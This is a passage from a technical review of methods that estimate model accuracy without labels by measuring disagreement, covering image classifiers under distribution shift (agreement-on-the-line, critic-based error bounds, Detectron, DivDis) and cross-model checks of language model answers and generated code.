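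*Accuracy on the Line* describes a simple case in which the line for accuracy can be derived. Suppose the two classes form Gaussian clouds centred at μ and −μ, each with spread σ, and a linear classifier with weights θ separates them. The probit of its accuracy is

z = θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖)

Now suppose the shift multiplies μ by α and the spread by γ, and also moves the centres by β in a random direction Δ. The new probit is

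z′ = (α/γ) × z + β θ·Δ / (γσ‖θ‖)

In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to θ, so the last term is small. All the classifiers then lie near a line with slope α/γ, however good or bad each one is.

The argument holds only if the direction of the shift is unrelated to what the classifiers learned. If a new laboratory stains its tissue differently, and only some networks rely on colour, the last term could be large for those networks and small for the rest. That would scatter the points, as happened with Camelyon17, though the cause there may be different.

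This explains why accuracy follows a line, but not why agreement should follow the same one. *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions* (2023) studies disagreement in a mathematical model where the numbers of examples, inputs and features all grow together. When a line appears in that model, the lines for error and disagreement have the same slope but can have different intercepts. If the hospital's accuracy line had an intercept of −0.5 instead of −0.3, classifier A's true accuracy would be 70%, not 77%, and it would be impossible to detect this from the agreement rates.

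In Baek and colleagues' tests, the lines for accuracy and agreement usually had similar intercepts. For satellite images, the intercepts were −0.16 for accuracy and −0.12 for agreement, a difference that changes an estimate by less than 2 percentage points. Random forests and several other older methods also often produced a line for agreement, but it differed from the line for accuracy.

### Comparing probabilities instead of top answers

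Like a count of votes in an ensemble, the agreement rate ignores how confident the models are. Schirmer, Zhang and Nalisnick (2023), in *Beyond Top-Class Agreement*, replaced it with measures that compare all the probabilities two models output. One is the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical predictions and 1 for predictions with nothing in common:

H = √(sum over labels of (√p − √q)²) / √2

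Here p and q are the probabilities that the two models assign to the same label. For the two pairs of binary classifiers compared earlier, H is only 0.01 when the probabilities are 51% and 49%, but 0.41 when they are 99% and 60%.

Schirmer and colleagues used these measures in ALine-D with 19 networks and artificially corrupted images. The line fitted well for every measure on 22 corruptions. The Hellinger distance gave the smallest percentage error on 17 of them, but most of these were mild. Over all the corruptions of CIFAR-10, the median error was 8% for top answers and 10% for the Hellinger distance, so comparing top answers was safer when the line fitted poorly. Each measure also defines error in its own way, such as the Hellinger distance between a prediction and the true label, so a smaller percentage error may not mean a better estimate of ordinary accuracy.

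They also found that the linear trends weakened as calibration error grew, whichever measure they used. ALine does not assume calibration, but it seems to work best when models are well calibrated, so Kirsch and Gal's concern still matters in practice.

### Fine-tuned foundation models

Foundation models are large models that developers pretrain on broad data and then adapt to particular tasks, often with only light training. Agreement-on-the-line works only if agreement falls along with accuracy under a shift, but lightly trained copies of one model may keep making the same mistakes, and so keep agreeing as their accuracy falls.

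*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tested three ways to make the copies differ. The first gave each copy different random starting weights in its last layer, which turns the model's internal representation into an answer. The second gave each copy the training examples in a different order, and the third trained each copy on its own random 10% of the data. The table gives ALine-D's average error as a percentage of the true score, so an error of 10% means 5 points if the true score is 50.

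| What varied | Corrupted CIFAR-10 images | Questions about Amazon reviews | Questions about Reddit posts | SNLI (pairs of sentences) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights of the last layer | 14.6% | 6.3% | 3.5% | 11.7% |
| Order of the examples | 37.0% | 10.3% | 9.6% | 15.4% |
| Subset of the data | 35.9% | 16.2% | 13.9% | 15.5% |

Only random starting weights reliably made the agreement line match the accuracy line. With the other two, the copies agreed almost as often on the new data as on the old, so the method would overestimate their accuracy.

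This seems to conflict with Jiang and colleagues' CIFAR-100 results, where different training data gave the best match and different initial weights did worse. But they compared disagreement with error on familiar data, while ALine depends on how much agreement falls when the data change. They also trained their networks from scratch. In the foundation-model study, all three kinds of variation worked for networks trained from scratch for up to 200 passes through the data. A possible explanation for the fine-tuned models is that light training leaves some of the last layer's random weights nearly unchanged if the training examples rarely use them. New data may use those weights more, so the copies give different answers.

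Models fine-tuned from different foundation models can also be used together. On language tasks, models fine-tuned from GPT-2, OPT, Llama 2 and several others all lay near one line. ALine-D's estimates for questions about Amazon reviews were off by 3.6%, compared with 24% for the confidence threshold. Earlier work on images found that different pretraining can put models on different accuracy lines, so mixing them is riskier for image tasks.

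The estimates were far off when the line fitted poorly. For ImageNet images with simulated glass blur, where a line explained 87% of the variation in agreement, ALine-D was off by 74%, compared with 16% for the confidence threshold. For the same blur on CIFAR-100, ALine-D was off by 66% even though the line explained 93% of the variation. The study therefore recommends the method only when the line explains more than 95%, and it found the confidence threshold generally better below that. The confidence threshold also did better this time on Camelyon17, with an error of 6.5% compared with 10.1%.

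These tests used language models with at most 7 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models of 2026, and mostly fine-tuned them for tasks with short answers. People usually prompt current language models without training them further. The study's closest test of this put questions to copies of OLMo-7B saved at different stages of pretraining, without any fine-tuning. The copies' accuracy on old data correlated only weakly with their accuracy on new data, and the same was true of their agreement, so the method could not reliably predict the copies' performance. A prompted model also has no new last layer to start from random weights, so a user would need another way to make the copies differ.

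## Training a second model to disagree as much as it can

Random starting weights and varied training data leave it to chance whether two models differ where it matters. A developer can instead train a second model, the critic, to match the first on familiar data and disagree with it on new data.

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) uses the example of training photographs in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. A classifier can label them all correctly by using either the animal or the background. Networks tend to learn the simpler feature, so several ordinarily trained networks may all rely on the background and agree that a cow in the desert is a camel. A second model trained to disagree with them can use the animal instead and still label every training photograph correctly. If it succeeds easily, the training photographs do not determine how to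 label a cow in the desert.

### A limit on the error

Rosenfeld and Garg use a critic to put an upper limit on a classifier's error after a shift. Their disagreement discrepancy measures how much more often the classifier h and the critic c disagree on new data than on old data:

Δ(h, c) = disagreement rate on new data − disagreement rate on old data

The true labels, y*, can take the critic's place in this formula. Disagreeing with the truth is the same as being wrong, so

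error on new data = error on old data + Δ(h, y*)

This is true by definition, but nobody can calculate Δ(h, y*) without labels for the new data. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore assume that the trained critic's discrepancy is at least as large as the truth's. It follows that

error on new data ≤ error on old data + Δ(h, c)

When the hospital in the earlier example installed its new scanner, each classifier's error rate rose from 10% to 30%, so the truth's discrepancy was 20 points. Suppose a critic disagrees with one of the classifiers on 3% of the old scans and 28% of the new ones. Its discrepancy is 25 points, which gives a valid limit of 35%. A critic with a discrepancy of 15 points would give a limit of 25%, which is too low. The hospital's ordinary second classifier would give an even lower limit of 10%, because it disagreed with the first on 4% of scans both before and after the change,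 so its discrepancy is zero.

These rates come from samples, so the full bound adds a term for chance:

√[(n_old + 4n_new) × ln(1/δ) / (2 × n_old × n_new)]

Here n_old and n_new are the numbers of inputs, and δ is the risk of failure the user accepts. With 1,000 scans of each kind and a δ of 1%, the term is 10.7 points, which raises the limit from 35% to about 46%. With 10,000 of each, it is 3.4 points.

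The assumption is plausible because the critic is trained to contradict the classifier, whereas the true labels are not chosen to do so. But a critic flexible enough to match the classifier on every old scan and contradict it on every new one would make the limit useless. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore allow only linear critics, which combine either the features the network has already learned or its logits (the raw scores it gives each label). They cite evidence that such simple functions can remain accurate after a shift, so the allowed critics may include one close to the truth.

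The bound was tested on 11 image datasets. The table covers networks trained in the ordinary way and some that also learned from unlabelled new images. All gaps are in percentage points.

| Method | Average gap between estimated and true accuracy | Shifts on which true error stayed within the estimate | Average overestimate of accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold | 6.7 | 30% | 8.4 |
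| Critic using features | 28.1 | 100% | none |
| Critic using logits | 15.0 | 98.9% | 0.1 |
| Critic using logits, without the term for chance | 8.3 | 75.6% | 7.2 |

Any method can overestimate accuracy less often by making its estimates more pessimistic. Rosenfeld and Garg tested this by lowering the confidence threshold's accuracy estimates by a margin learned from other data sets. With one such margin, the average gap was also 15.0 points, and the estimates did not exceed the true accuracy on 94.4% of shifts. But when they did exceed it, they were too high by 8.8 points on average, so the critic's main advantage was in the worst cases.

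They also predicted that the bound would be less reliable for networks trained to represent old and new inputs similarly, because this training removes features a critic could use to treat them differently. For these networks, the bound based on logits held on only 75% of shifts, while the looser bound based on features held on all of them.

Someone who later obtains labels can check the assumption. Rosenfeld and Garg did this for shifts with at least 500 test images. They confirmed the assumption with near certainty for 56% of these shifts when the critic used features and for 26% when it used logits. The other cases were inconclusive.

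Mishra and Liu (2025) point out in *ODD* that the critic's training goals conflict when a new scan looks just like an old one, because the critic has to contradict the classifier on the new scan and agree with it on the old one. In simulations where old and new data overlapped heavily, critics began to disagree with the classifier even on old data, and the bound became needlessly pessimistic.

Their remedy is to train another model to tell old inputs from new ones, and to weight each new input by that model's estimated probability that it is new. An unusual scan might get a weight of 0.95, and a scan that could have come from either scanner might get 0.5. This further assumes that, where the old and new data overlap, the classifier is wrong no more often on the new data than on the old.

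In Mishra and Liu's tests, the weighting reduced the average gap from 15.3 to 11.9 points for critics using logits. But the bound held on 93.4% of shifts, down from 98.9%, although they had set δ to allow failures on only 1%. They suspect the method sometimes overestimated the overlap. The failures were mostly small. On shifts where only the new bound failed, it overestimated accuracy by an average of 2.5 points.

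### A test that works with ten patients

A hospital may want to detect unreliable predictions before it has collected thousands of new scans. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) presents Detectron, a statistical test that needs as few as ten unlabelled inputs.

Detectron trains a second model, the critic, to classify the training data correctly while disagreeing with the classifier on new inputs. The reward for disagreeing on all the new inputs is smaller than the reward for getting one more training example right, so the training data take priority. Detectron then sets aside the inputs on which the critic disagreed and trains another critic on the rest, up to five times. Its output is the share of new inputs on which at least one critic disagreed with the classifier.

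A flexible network can also learn to contradict the classifier on some familiar inputs. To get a baseline for this share, Detectron repeats the procedure on 100 random sets of N familiar inputs not used in training. With N = 10, the test would raise an alarm if critics contradicted the classifier on at most four inputs in 95 of those sets, but on seven of the ten new inputs.

The next table gives the share of shifted samples that each method detected, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The entropy version of Detectron measures the uncertainty in the average prediction of the classifier and its critics, instead of counting disagreements.

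| Data | Number of inputs | Disagreement in an ordinary ensemble | Detectron, disagreement | Detectron, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 photographs | 10 | 23% | 37% | 35% |
| CIFAR-10.1 photographs | 50 | 74% | 83% | 92% |
| Camelyon17 tissue images | 10 | 10% | 97% | 97% |
| Camelyon17 tissue images | 50 | 13% | 96% | 100% |
| Heart-disease records | 10 | 2% | 24% | 45% |
| Heart-disease records | 50 | 32% | 82% | 100% |

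The tissue images give the best evidence that ordinary networks can agree because of shared tendencies, even when their predictions are unreliable. The classifier's accuracy fell from 93% to 81% at the new hospital, but disagreement in an ordinary ensemble barely revealed the drop. Critics with the same architecture disagreed much more on the same images once training rewarded disagreement. The heart-disease comparison is less direct, because the critics were decision trees and the ordinary ensemble consisted of neural networks. Other methods also caught up as the samples got larger. One that trains a classifier to tell old records from new ones detected 98% of the heart-disease samples when each contained 50 patients.

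Detectron's disagreements also seem to identify the classifier's mistakes. As each additional critic removed the photographs on which it disagreed with the classifier, the classifier's accuracy on the remaining photographs rose.

Ginsberg and colleagues call a shift "harmful", the word in their paper's title, if models that do well on the old data disagree more on the new data, whether or not the deployed model makes more errors. All three shifts in the table reduced performance, so these results don't show how often the test would raise an alarm over a harmless change. The test also assumes that the correct answer for a given input stays the same. If the hospital changed its criteria for diagnosing heart disease without any change in its patients, the records would look the same and Detectron would not detect the change.

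### A flaw in how critics learn

Networks learn by gradually reducing a number called the loss. A count of disagreements changes in jumps, so it is unsuitable as a loss, and developers use a smooth substitute meant to have the same effect. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, prove that when there are more than two labels, minimizing the losses used by Rosenfeld and Garg and by Detectron may not maximize the discrepancy, even with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible critic.

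Suppose there are five labels, and the classifier gives label A to a kind of scan that is twice as common in the new data as in the old. The critic should disagree with the classifier on these scans, because each disagreement on old data comes with two on new data. But Detectron's loss rewards the critic for spreading its probability evenly over the other four labels. With equal weight on the old and new data, the total loss is lowest when A gets a probability of one third and each other label gets one sixth. A is still the critic's top answer, so the critic agrees with the classifier on all these scans.

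Marchant and colleagues propose a loss that depends only on p, the probability that the critic gives to the classifier's label:

loss = −log(1 − p)

They present a proof that minimising this loss, along with the usual loss for agreement on old data, always leads to the largest discrepancy under the same ideal conditions. The example above appears to be an exception. The total loss is again lowest when A gets one third, but it doesn't depend on how the critic divides the other two thirds. The critic disagrees with the classifier if it puts them all on one label, but still agrees if it divides them evenly. So minimising the new loss can lead to the right solution, which the older loss rules out, but doesn't seem to guarantee it.

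In almost 80% of 130 combinations of model and shift, the new loss gave a discrepancy at least as large as Rosenfeld and Garg's loss did. Larger discrepancies make the bound more conservative, and it did fail less often with the new loss. With either loss, though, it failed more often than its guarantee allows when δ was small. On heart-disease records with five levels of severity, the new loss also raised Detectron's AUROC from 0.821 to 0.908 for detecting a shift using ten patients.

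### Features that the data leave undecided

The same kind of training can produce better classifiers as well as warnings. Lee and colleagues mention X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung, many of which show a drain that doctors inserted to treat it. A classifier can learn to detect the drain instead of the condition, and then fail on untreated patients. A second classifier that relies on the appearance of the lung would reveal the problem by disagreeing about those patients.

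DivDis, the method in Lee and colleagues' paper, trains one network with two or more "heads", separate final layers that each give an answer. All the heads learn the training labels. On unlabelled new data, training makes their answers statistically independent, so one head's answer doesn't help predict another's. Rewarding opposite answers instead could produce a head that uses the same feature as the first and reverses its conclusion.

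Disagreement between the heads doesn't show which one is right, so in DivDis a person labels a few of the inputs on which they differ most. One label for a cow in the desert would be enough to choose between a head that relies on the animal and one that relies on the background. Lee and colleagues tested this on photographs of birds. In the training photographs, water birds always appeared over water and land birds over land. DivDis reached 82.4% accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background. An ordinary two-member ensemble reached 34.8%, and using labels to choose its better member raised that only to 36.0%, because training had not produced a good alternative to choose.

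Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, present D-BAT, a method that trains networks one after another. The first learns normally, and the second learns the same labels while disagreeing with the first on unlabelled data. In one test, the colour of a handwritten digit matched its value during training but was random during testing. An ordinary network got 12.3% of the test digits right, and the better of the two D-BAT networks got 90.2%. On photographs of household and office objects, which had no obvious shortcut like colour, D-BAT improved accuracy by less than one percentage point.

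D-BAT can also make an ensemble less confident about unfamiliar inputs. Pagliardini and colleagues trained four-member ensembles with and without D-BAT on five kinds of object, then tested them on pictures of other things. The ordinary ensemble often gave its answer a probability above 90%, while the D-BAT ensemble usually gave its answer a probability below 70%. The D-BAT ensemble was slightly less accurate on familiar objects, at 91.2% compared with 92%.

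These gains depend heavily on the unlabelled data. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* that D-BAT works best when the shortcut gives the wrong answer on every unlabelled input. If all the unlabelled cows stand on sand and all the camels on grass, a network that always contradicts the background classifier has to identify the animal. If half the cows stand on grass, the background classifier is right about those cows, so training for disagreement favours a network that gets them wrong. DivDis works best in this second case, because it trains the networks' predictions to be independent rather than always opposed. Moving away from the best mix reduced accuracy by up to 30 points.

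Benoit and colleagues also found that choosing the second-best combination of architecture and pretraining could lower performance by up to 20 points. Training more than two varied models did not meaningfully improve performance. A developer therefore cannot count on a larger set of disagreeing models to include one that uses the right feature.

### When a critic can contradict anything

A neural network can memorise arbitrary answers, so with enough training a critic can contradict a classifier on almost any input. Ginsberg and colleagues found that disagreement at first rose much faster on shifted photographs than on familiar ones, but eventually approached 100% on both, which made the comparison useless. They therefore limit the training and stop it if the critic's accuracy on held-out familiar data falls by more than 5%. In one test with 100 photographs per sample, ten rounds of training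 on small batches were enough to distinguish shifted samples from familiar ones almost perfectly.

A critic that is too simple can instead disagree too little. Ginsberg and colleagues illustrate this with points separated by a curved boundary. If the classifier and critic can only draw straight lines, they may have to agree on distant points that a curve would label differently. The amount of disagreement therefore depends partly on the developer's choice of critic, which reflects an assumption about how complicated the true rule might be.

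Rosenfeld and Garg's critics use only what the original network has computed, so, like ensemble members that share one representation, they cannot respond to anything in the input that those computations leave out. The discrepancy can therefore be low even when the network's predictions are unreliable.

Even a well-chosen critic measures how much the training data leave open, which can be very different from how often the classifier is wrong. Suppose a classifier has learned to recognise cows and camels by the animal, and all the new photographs show cows on sand and camels on grass. A critic that uses the background would match it on every training photograph and contradict it on every new one. The discrepancy would be 100 points, although the classifier made no mistakes. The bound would still be valid, since it is only an upper limit, but a hospital that relied on this evidence might withdraw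 a classifier that works. Labelling a few of the disputed cases, as DivDis does, would show whether the classifier or the critic was right.

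## Using one language model to check another

Most users of a language model cannot train a critic for it, but they can ask it the same question several times. The model picks each word or part of a word partly at random, so its answers can differ. Developers often take high agreement among the answers, called self-consistency, as a sign that an answer is right. This check is limited because every answer comes from the same model. Random mistakes tend to vary from one answer to the next, but if the model has learned something false, the same mistake can appear in all of them.

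### Mistakes that recur in every sample

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, asked ten models 22,267 factual questions and looked for confident errors, meaning wrong answers whose tokens the model gave an average probability of at least 95%. They sampled ten new answers for each of 1,000 such errors. Mistral-7B repeated its mistake about 68% of the time and Qwen3-8B about 72%. The right answer appeared in at most 7% of the new samples.

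They then tested whether self-consistency could separate 500 confident right answers from 500 confident wrong ones. Its AUROC was 0.535 for Mistral-7B and 0.516 for Qwen3-8B, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. The entropy of each model's own output probabilities did better, at 0.686 and 0.732.

The near-chance figures are uncertain because they conflict with another result from Huang and colleagues, who also report that self-consistency caught 95% of the errors with a false-alarm rate of 8.2% for one model and zero for the other. Those rates would require AUROCs of at least 0.87 and 0.95, so some of the reported numbers must be wrong. Other evidence favours the near-chance figures. In a separate test on LLaMA-3-8B, checking ten samples for agreement removed only 6.8% of confident errors while keeping 97% of the right answers. A 2025 experiment by Tan and colleagues used semantic entropy,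 which groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they are spread over the groups. Its AUROC was 0.88 for errors that varied between samples but 0.46 for errors that appeared in every sample.

The training that turns a raw language model into an assistant may be part of the cause. In the five model families that Huang and colleagues tested, the assistant versions made 10 to 35 times as many confident errors as the raw versions. For Qwen3-8B, the number rose from 50 to 1,768.

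Reasoning before answering has a mixed effect. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, used two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without a written chain of reasoning, so the weights were the same in both conditions. The study measured the chance that two wrong answers to the same question match. If n of the sampled answers are wrong and nₐ of them give the particular answer a, this chance is

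C = sum over wrong answers of nₐ(nₐ − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

C is the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem match. If four of six wrong answers are "12" and two are "15", C is (12 + 2)/30, or 0.47. Reasoning raised C in all ten comparisons, which covered two model sizes and five benchmarks. For the larger model on a set of mathematics problems, C rose from 0.30 to 0.49. But reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which the models got fewer than half of their samples right, from 37% to 14%. The two effects roughly cancelled out in the accuracy of majority votes, but the remaining errors were harder to detect from disagreement.

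More samples do not help if the model's most likely answer is wrong. Suppose it gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40% of the time, independently in each sample. A single sample is right 40% of the time, a majority of five samples 32%, and a majority of 51 about 7%. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much of the agreement on wrong answers such fixed tendencies can explain. The estimate was nearly all of the agreement for five open-weight models. For GPT-4.1, it was 81–93% on multiple-choice science questions and 59–78% on competition mathematics, although the GPT-4.1 data came from a different sampling procedure.

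Self-consistency still has some value. In the data that Zhang and colleagues analysed, agreement had an AUROC between 0.61 and 0.85. The near-chance results come from answers selected for high confidence, where few errors vary between samples.

### Measuring the second model's surprise

A different model may not have learned the same mistake. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, propose a cheap way to use one. The second model reads the question and the first model's answer, and for each token of the answer it calculates the probability that it would have given to that token itself. Low probabilities mean that the answer is surprising. The score is the cross-model perplexity:

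CMP = exp[−(1/T) × sum over t of log p₂(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)]

Here x is the question, yₜ is the t-th token of the answer, T is the number of tokens, and p₂ is the second model's probability. A score of 1 means the second model was certain of every token. A score of 5 means each token was, on average, as surprising as one picked from five equally likely options.

Suppose the question is when the United States entered the Second World War, and the first model answers "1942" in two tokens, "19" and "42". The second model gives "19" a probability of 0.95. After "19", it gives "41" a probability of 0.94 and "42" only 0.04. The product for "1942" is 0.95 × 0.04 = 0.038, so the score is 1/√0.038, or about 5.1. The score for the correct answer, "1941", would have been about 1.06. If the first model gave its own two tokens probabilities of 0.95 and 0.90, its perplexity would be about 1.08, which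 is too low to reveal the error.

Gorbett and Jana also test cross-model entropy (CME), the entropy of the second model's probabilities, averaged over the positions in the answer. CME measures the second model's own uncertainty, although Gorbett and Jana describe both scores as disagreement. In the example, the second model gives "41" a probability near 1 after "19", so its entropy there is low whether the first model wrote "41" or "42".

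They tested both scores on pairs drawn from seven models with 270 million to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the average AUROC for detecting the first model's errors. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, TriviaQA has trivia questions with or without a text that contains the answer, and GSM8K has arithmetic word problems that the models solved step by step.

| Benchmark | First model's entropy | First model's perplexity | CMP | CME |
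|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.595 | 0.607 | 0.727 | 0.625 |
| TriviaQA with text | 0.732 | 0.658 | 0.656 | 0.743 |
| TriviaQA without text | 0.779 | 0.687 | 0.750 | 0.738 |
| GSM8K | 0.584 | 0.533 | 0.623 | 0.621 |

CMP was clearly better than the first model's own signals only on MMLU. For one pair of models on that benchmark, the first model's accuracy was 74 percentage points higher on the fifth of its answers least surprising to the second model than on the most surprising fifth. Sorting the same answers by the first model's own entropy gave a difference of 23 points.

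On TriviaQA with text, the first model's own perplexity beat CMP in 6 of the 14 pairs. When Qwen-7B checked Llama-3-8B, for instance, CMP had an AUROC of 0.772, compared with 0.885 for Llama's own perplexity. CMP can also penalise an answer for its wording. A second model that would have written "USA" may give "the United States" a low probability, although the two mean the same thing.

The small gain on GSM8K may be due partly to averaging. In a 100-token solution where one token has a probability of 0.04 and the rest have 0.95, the unlikely token raises the score only from 1.05 to 1.09. But averaging is not the whole explanation, because scoring only the final number worked slightly worse than scoring the full solution (average AUROC of 0.618 versus 0.663 over eight pairs).

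On GSM8K, it worked much better to have the second model solve the problem itself and a program compare the two final answers. This check had an average AUROC of 0.898. On MMLU, for the 13 pairs whose accuracies differed by more than 5 points, it was barely better than CMP, at 0.756 compared with 0.749. CMP takes less compute, because a model can read a whole answer in one pass but needs a separate pass for every token it writes. Asking the second model directly whether the answer was correct also took one pass, but gave average AUROCs of only 0.51 to 0.60.

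### Disagreement or greater knowledge?

A second model can detect the first model's errors simply because it is more accurate. Qwen-7B solved 90% of the problems in GSM8K, so comparing a weaker model's answers with Qwen-7B's is close to marking them with an answer key. This is useful to someone running a small model to save money, but it doesn't help to check the best model available.

Gorbett and Jana argue that on MMLU, it matters more that the checking model was trained differently than that it is more capable. Their strongest pair had two models of the same size. When Qwen-7B checked OLMo-7B, CMP had an AUROC of 0.896, compared with 0.503 for OLMo's own entropy. Across pairs, CMP's AUROC had almost no correlation with the gap in accuracy between the two models (0.12). On TriviaQA the correlation was 0.63, which suggests that the second model needs to know facts that the first one lacks.

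However, models of the same size can have different abilities. Qwen-7B answered 72% of the MMLU questions correctly and OLMo-7B 56%. Only two MMLU pairs had nearly equal accuracy. When OLMo-7B checked Mistral-7B, the AUROC was 0.584, well below the 0.726 of Mistral's own perplexity. When Llama-1B checked Qwen-0.5B, the AUROC was 0.580, about the same as for Qwen's own entropy. The published results give a correlation of 0.12 only if these two pairs are left out. With all 15 pairs, the correlation is 0.32, which is still not statistically significant in such a small sample.

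Once the second model is clearly better than the first, a larger gap may not help much on MMLU, but these results give no good evidence that an equally accurate model is enough. The experiments never paired a model with a less accurate second model, so they don't show whether a weaker model can check a stronger one.

### Comparing meanings across several models

*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of wording by comparing what the answers mean. A separate model turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The angle between two embeddings measures how similar the answers are. Semantic entropy puts two answers either in the same group or in different groups, but this method can score them as partly alike. It also needs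 only the text of the answers, so it works with commercial models whose probabilities are unavailable.

The method calculates three scores for the model under test:

within-model uncertainty = 1 − average similarity among its own answers

total uncertainty = 1 − average similarity between its answers and those of a group of models

cross-model disagreement = total uncertainty − within-model uncertainty

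Suppose five models are asked for the capital of Australia. The model under test always answers "Sydney", one other model gives the same answer, and three answer "Canberra". If identical answers have a similarity of 1 and the two cities have a similarity of 0.4, the average similarity to the group (which includes the model itself) is (1 + 1 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4)/5, or 0.64. The within-model uncertainty is zero because the model's answer never varies, but the total uncertainty is 1 − 0.64, or 0.36.

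The total measures how far the model's answers lie from the group's. Hamidieh and colleagues describe it as the sum of the other two scores, which is true by definition because one of those scores is the total minus the other, the within-model uncertainty.

The experiments tested five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from different companies, on ten tasks with 100 prompts each. A larger language model judged which answers were correct. For a fair comparison, self-consistency used ten answers from one model, and the total used two answers from each of five models. The table gives the average AUROC for six of the tasks.

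| Task | Self-consistency | Cross-model disagreement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several documents) | 0.582 | 0.654 | 0.733 |
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 0.659 | 0.774 | 0.800 |
| TriviaQA | 0.774 | 0.600 | 0.817 |
| XSum (summaries) | 0.603 | 0.527 | 0.707 |
| GSM8K | 0.617 | 0.529 | 0.651 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.533 | 0.541 | 0.557 |

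With all models and tasks combined, adding the extra models raised the AUROC from 0.707 to 0.746. They helped most where self-consistency was weakest. Among the 5% of answers with the lowest within-model uncertainty, wrong answers had clearly higher cross-model disagreement than right ones.

Another test on TriviaQA compared taking more samples from one model with asking more models. Going from 5 samples to 20 raised the AUROC of self-consistency by at most 0.06. One answer from each of five models gave an AUROC 0.08 to 0.16 higher than 20 answers from one model. These gains are larger than the TriviaQA gain in the table, so their size is uncertain, but asking different models worked better in both tests.

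This study also gives better evidence that disagreement itself is useful. The five models were similar in size, and a single second model less than half the size of the first still improved on self-consistency. A group of models with 7–9 billion parameters also improved on it when checking a 32-billion-parameter model on TriviaQA, although the AUROC tended to fall as the model being checked got larger.

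### When several answers are right

Suppose a user asks for a country that borders France. One model always answers "Spain", another always "Italy", and a third always "Belgium". Each model has zero within-model uncertainty and disagrees with the other two, yet all three answers are right. A group of models that were each confidently wrong in a different way could produce the same scores.

Disagreement between models is least reliable as a warning on open-ended tasks, since two good summaries of an article can stress different points. On XSum, cross-model disagreement alone had an AUROC of 0.527, close to guessing. Hamidieh and colleagues conclude that the method works best when a question has a single correct answer that models phrase in similar ways.

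An accurate model can also trigger false alarms when the other models are wrong. If one of the five models had answered "Canberra" and the other four "Sydney", the correct model's total uncertainty would be 0.48 and the others' 0.12. Something similar may have happened on GSM8K. Llama-3.1-8B was the most accurate of the five models there, and comparing it with the others lowered its AUROC from 0.727 to 0.626.

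Across the data sets, cross-model disagreement was a better warning when the models tended to get the same questions right than when they were right about different questions (correlation 0.72). The ideal group of models would therefore agree on right answers and differ only in their mistakes. Choosing models merely because they disagree a lot will not produce such a group.

### Comparing what programs do

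Two programs can look different and do the same thing, or differ by one character and behave differently. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (Wei, Dong and colleagues, 2026) therefore runs programs from several language models on the same test inputs and groups two programs together only if their outputs match on every input. The method doesn't require the correct outputs, and unlike the round trips discussed earlier, it doesn't need a reversed version of the problem.

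Let p(s) be the share of programs in group s, averaged over the models with equal weight. The ensemble semantic entropy is

H = −sum over s of p(s) log p(s)

This equals the average entropy within each model plus the disagreement between models, as in the entropy formula at the start of the report.

In one example, the program must go backwards through a list and collect certain numbers. Qwen3-8B wrote three programs that looked different but made the same mistake, so its own semantic entropy was zero. GLM4-9B wrote two programs that made another mistake. If those two also behave identically, each model's group has a weight of one half and the combined entropy is 1 bit, all of it from disagreement between the models. The score is a correct warning, even though no model found the right solution.

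Wei and colleagues measured how often programs agree on a wrong behaviour, using easy problems from the LiveCodeBench collection. They generated six programs per problem and looked at problems where at least three were wrong. At least five of the six shared the same wrong behaviour in 31% of these problems for GLM4-9B and 49% for Qwen3-8B. With three programs from each model, the figure was 6%. Some of this drop is automatic, because any group of five must then include programs from both models. In the remaining 6% of problems, agreement would be misleading even with both models.

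With the rate of wrongly accepted programs kept low, the ensemble score improved the accuracy of predictions about which programs were correct by 53.4%. Using the score to give a problem to a larger model only when the smaller ones disagreed took 64.9% less computation than drawing many samples from a single model, with similar performance.

Running programs compares their behaviour directly, but only on the chosen inputs. Two sorting programs can agree on every test and still differ on an empty list if no test includes one. Correct programs may also still disagree when a task has several right answers, such as finding any route through a maze. Wei and colleagues consider only problems with one correct behaviour.

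### Larger models, unfamiliar questions and long tasks

All six studies used standard benchmarks, and most of their models were small. The main test of cross-model disagreement on commercial models is by Hamidieh and colleagues, who used SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The total score raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The result for Claude is still only a little better than guessing. Both models are much older than the leading ones of late 2026.

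None of the studies tested a model on familiar data and then on shifted data, as the tests on image classifiers did. Huang and colleagues came closest to testing unfamiliar inputs. They sorted questions by how often people viewed the Wikipedia page of each question's subject. Confident errors were most common for subjects with between 10 and 10,000 views a month, so the models often gave confident answers on obscure topics. But the study checked each model only against itself. Althoubi trained a detector on one set of mathematics problems to combine six signals, including self-consistency, but it brought no improvement on four other benchmarks. A detector can therefore stop being useful when the questions change, even if the model it monitors stays the same.

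False alarms would probably be more common with agents that carry out long tasks. Two agents repairing the same program can both succeed even if they read different files first and edit the code in a different order. Comparing them step by step would flag many harmless differences. Comparing only the finished programs would avoid this, but any warning would come after the agents had acted.

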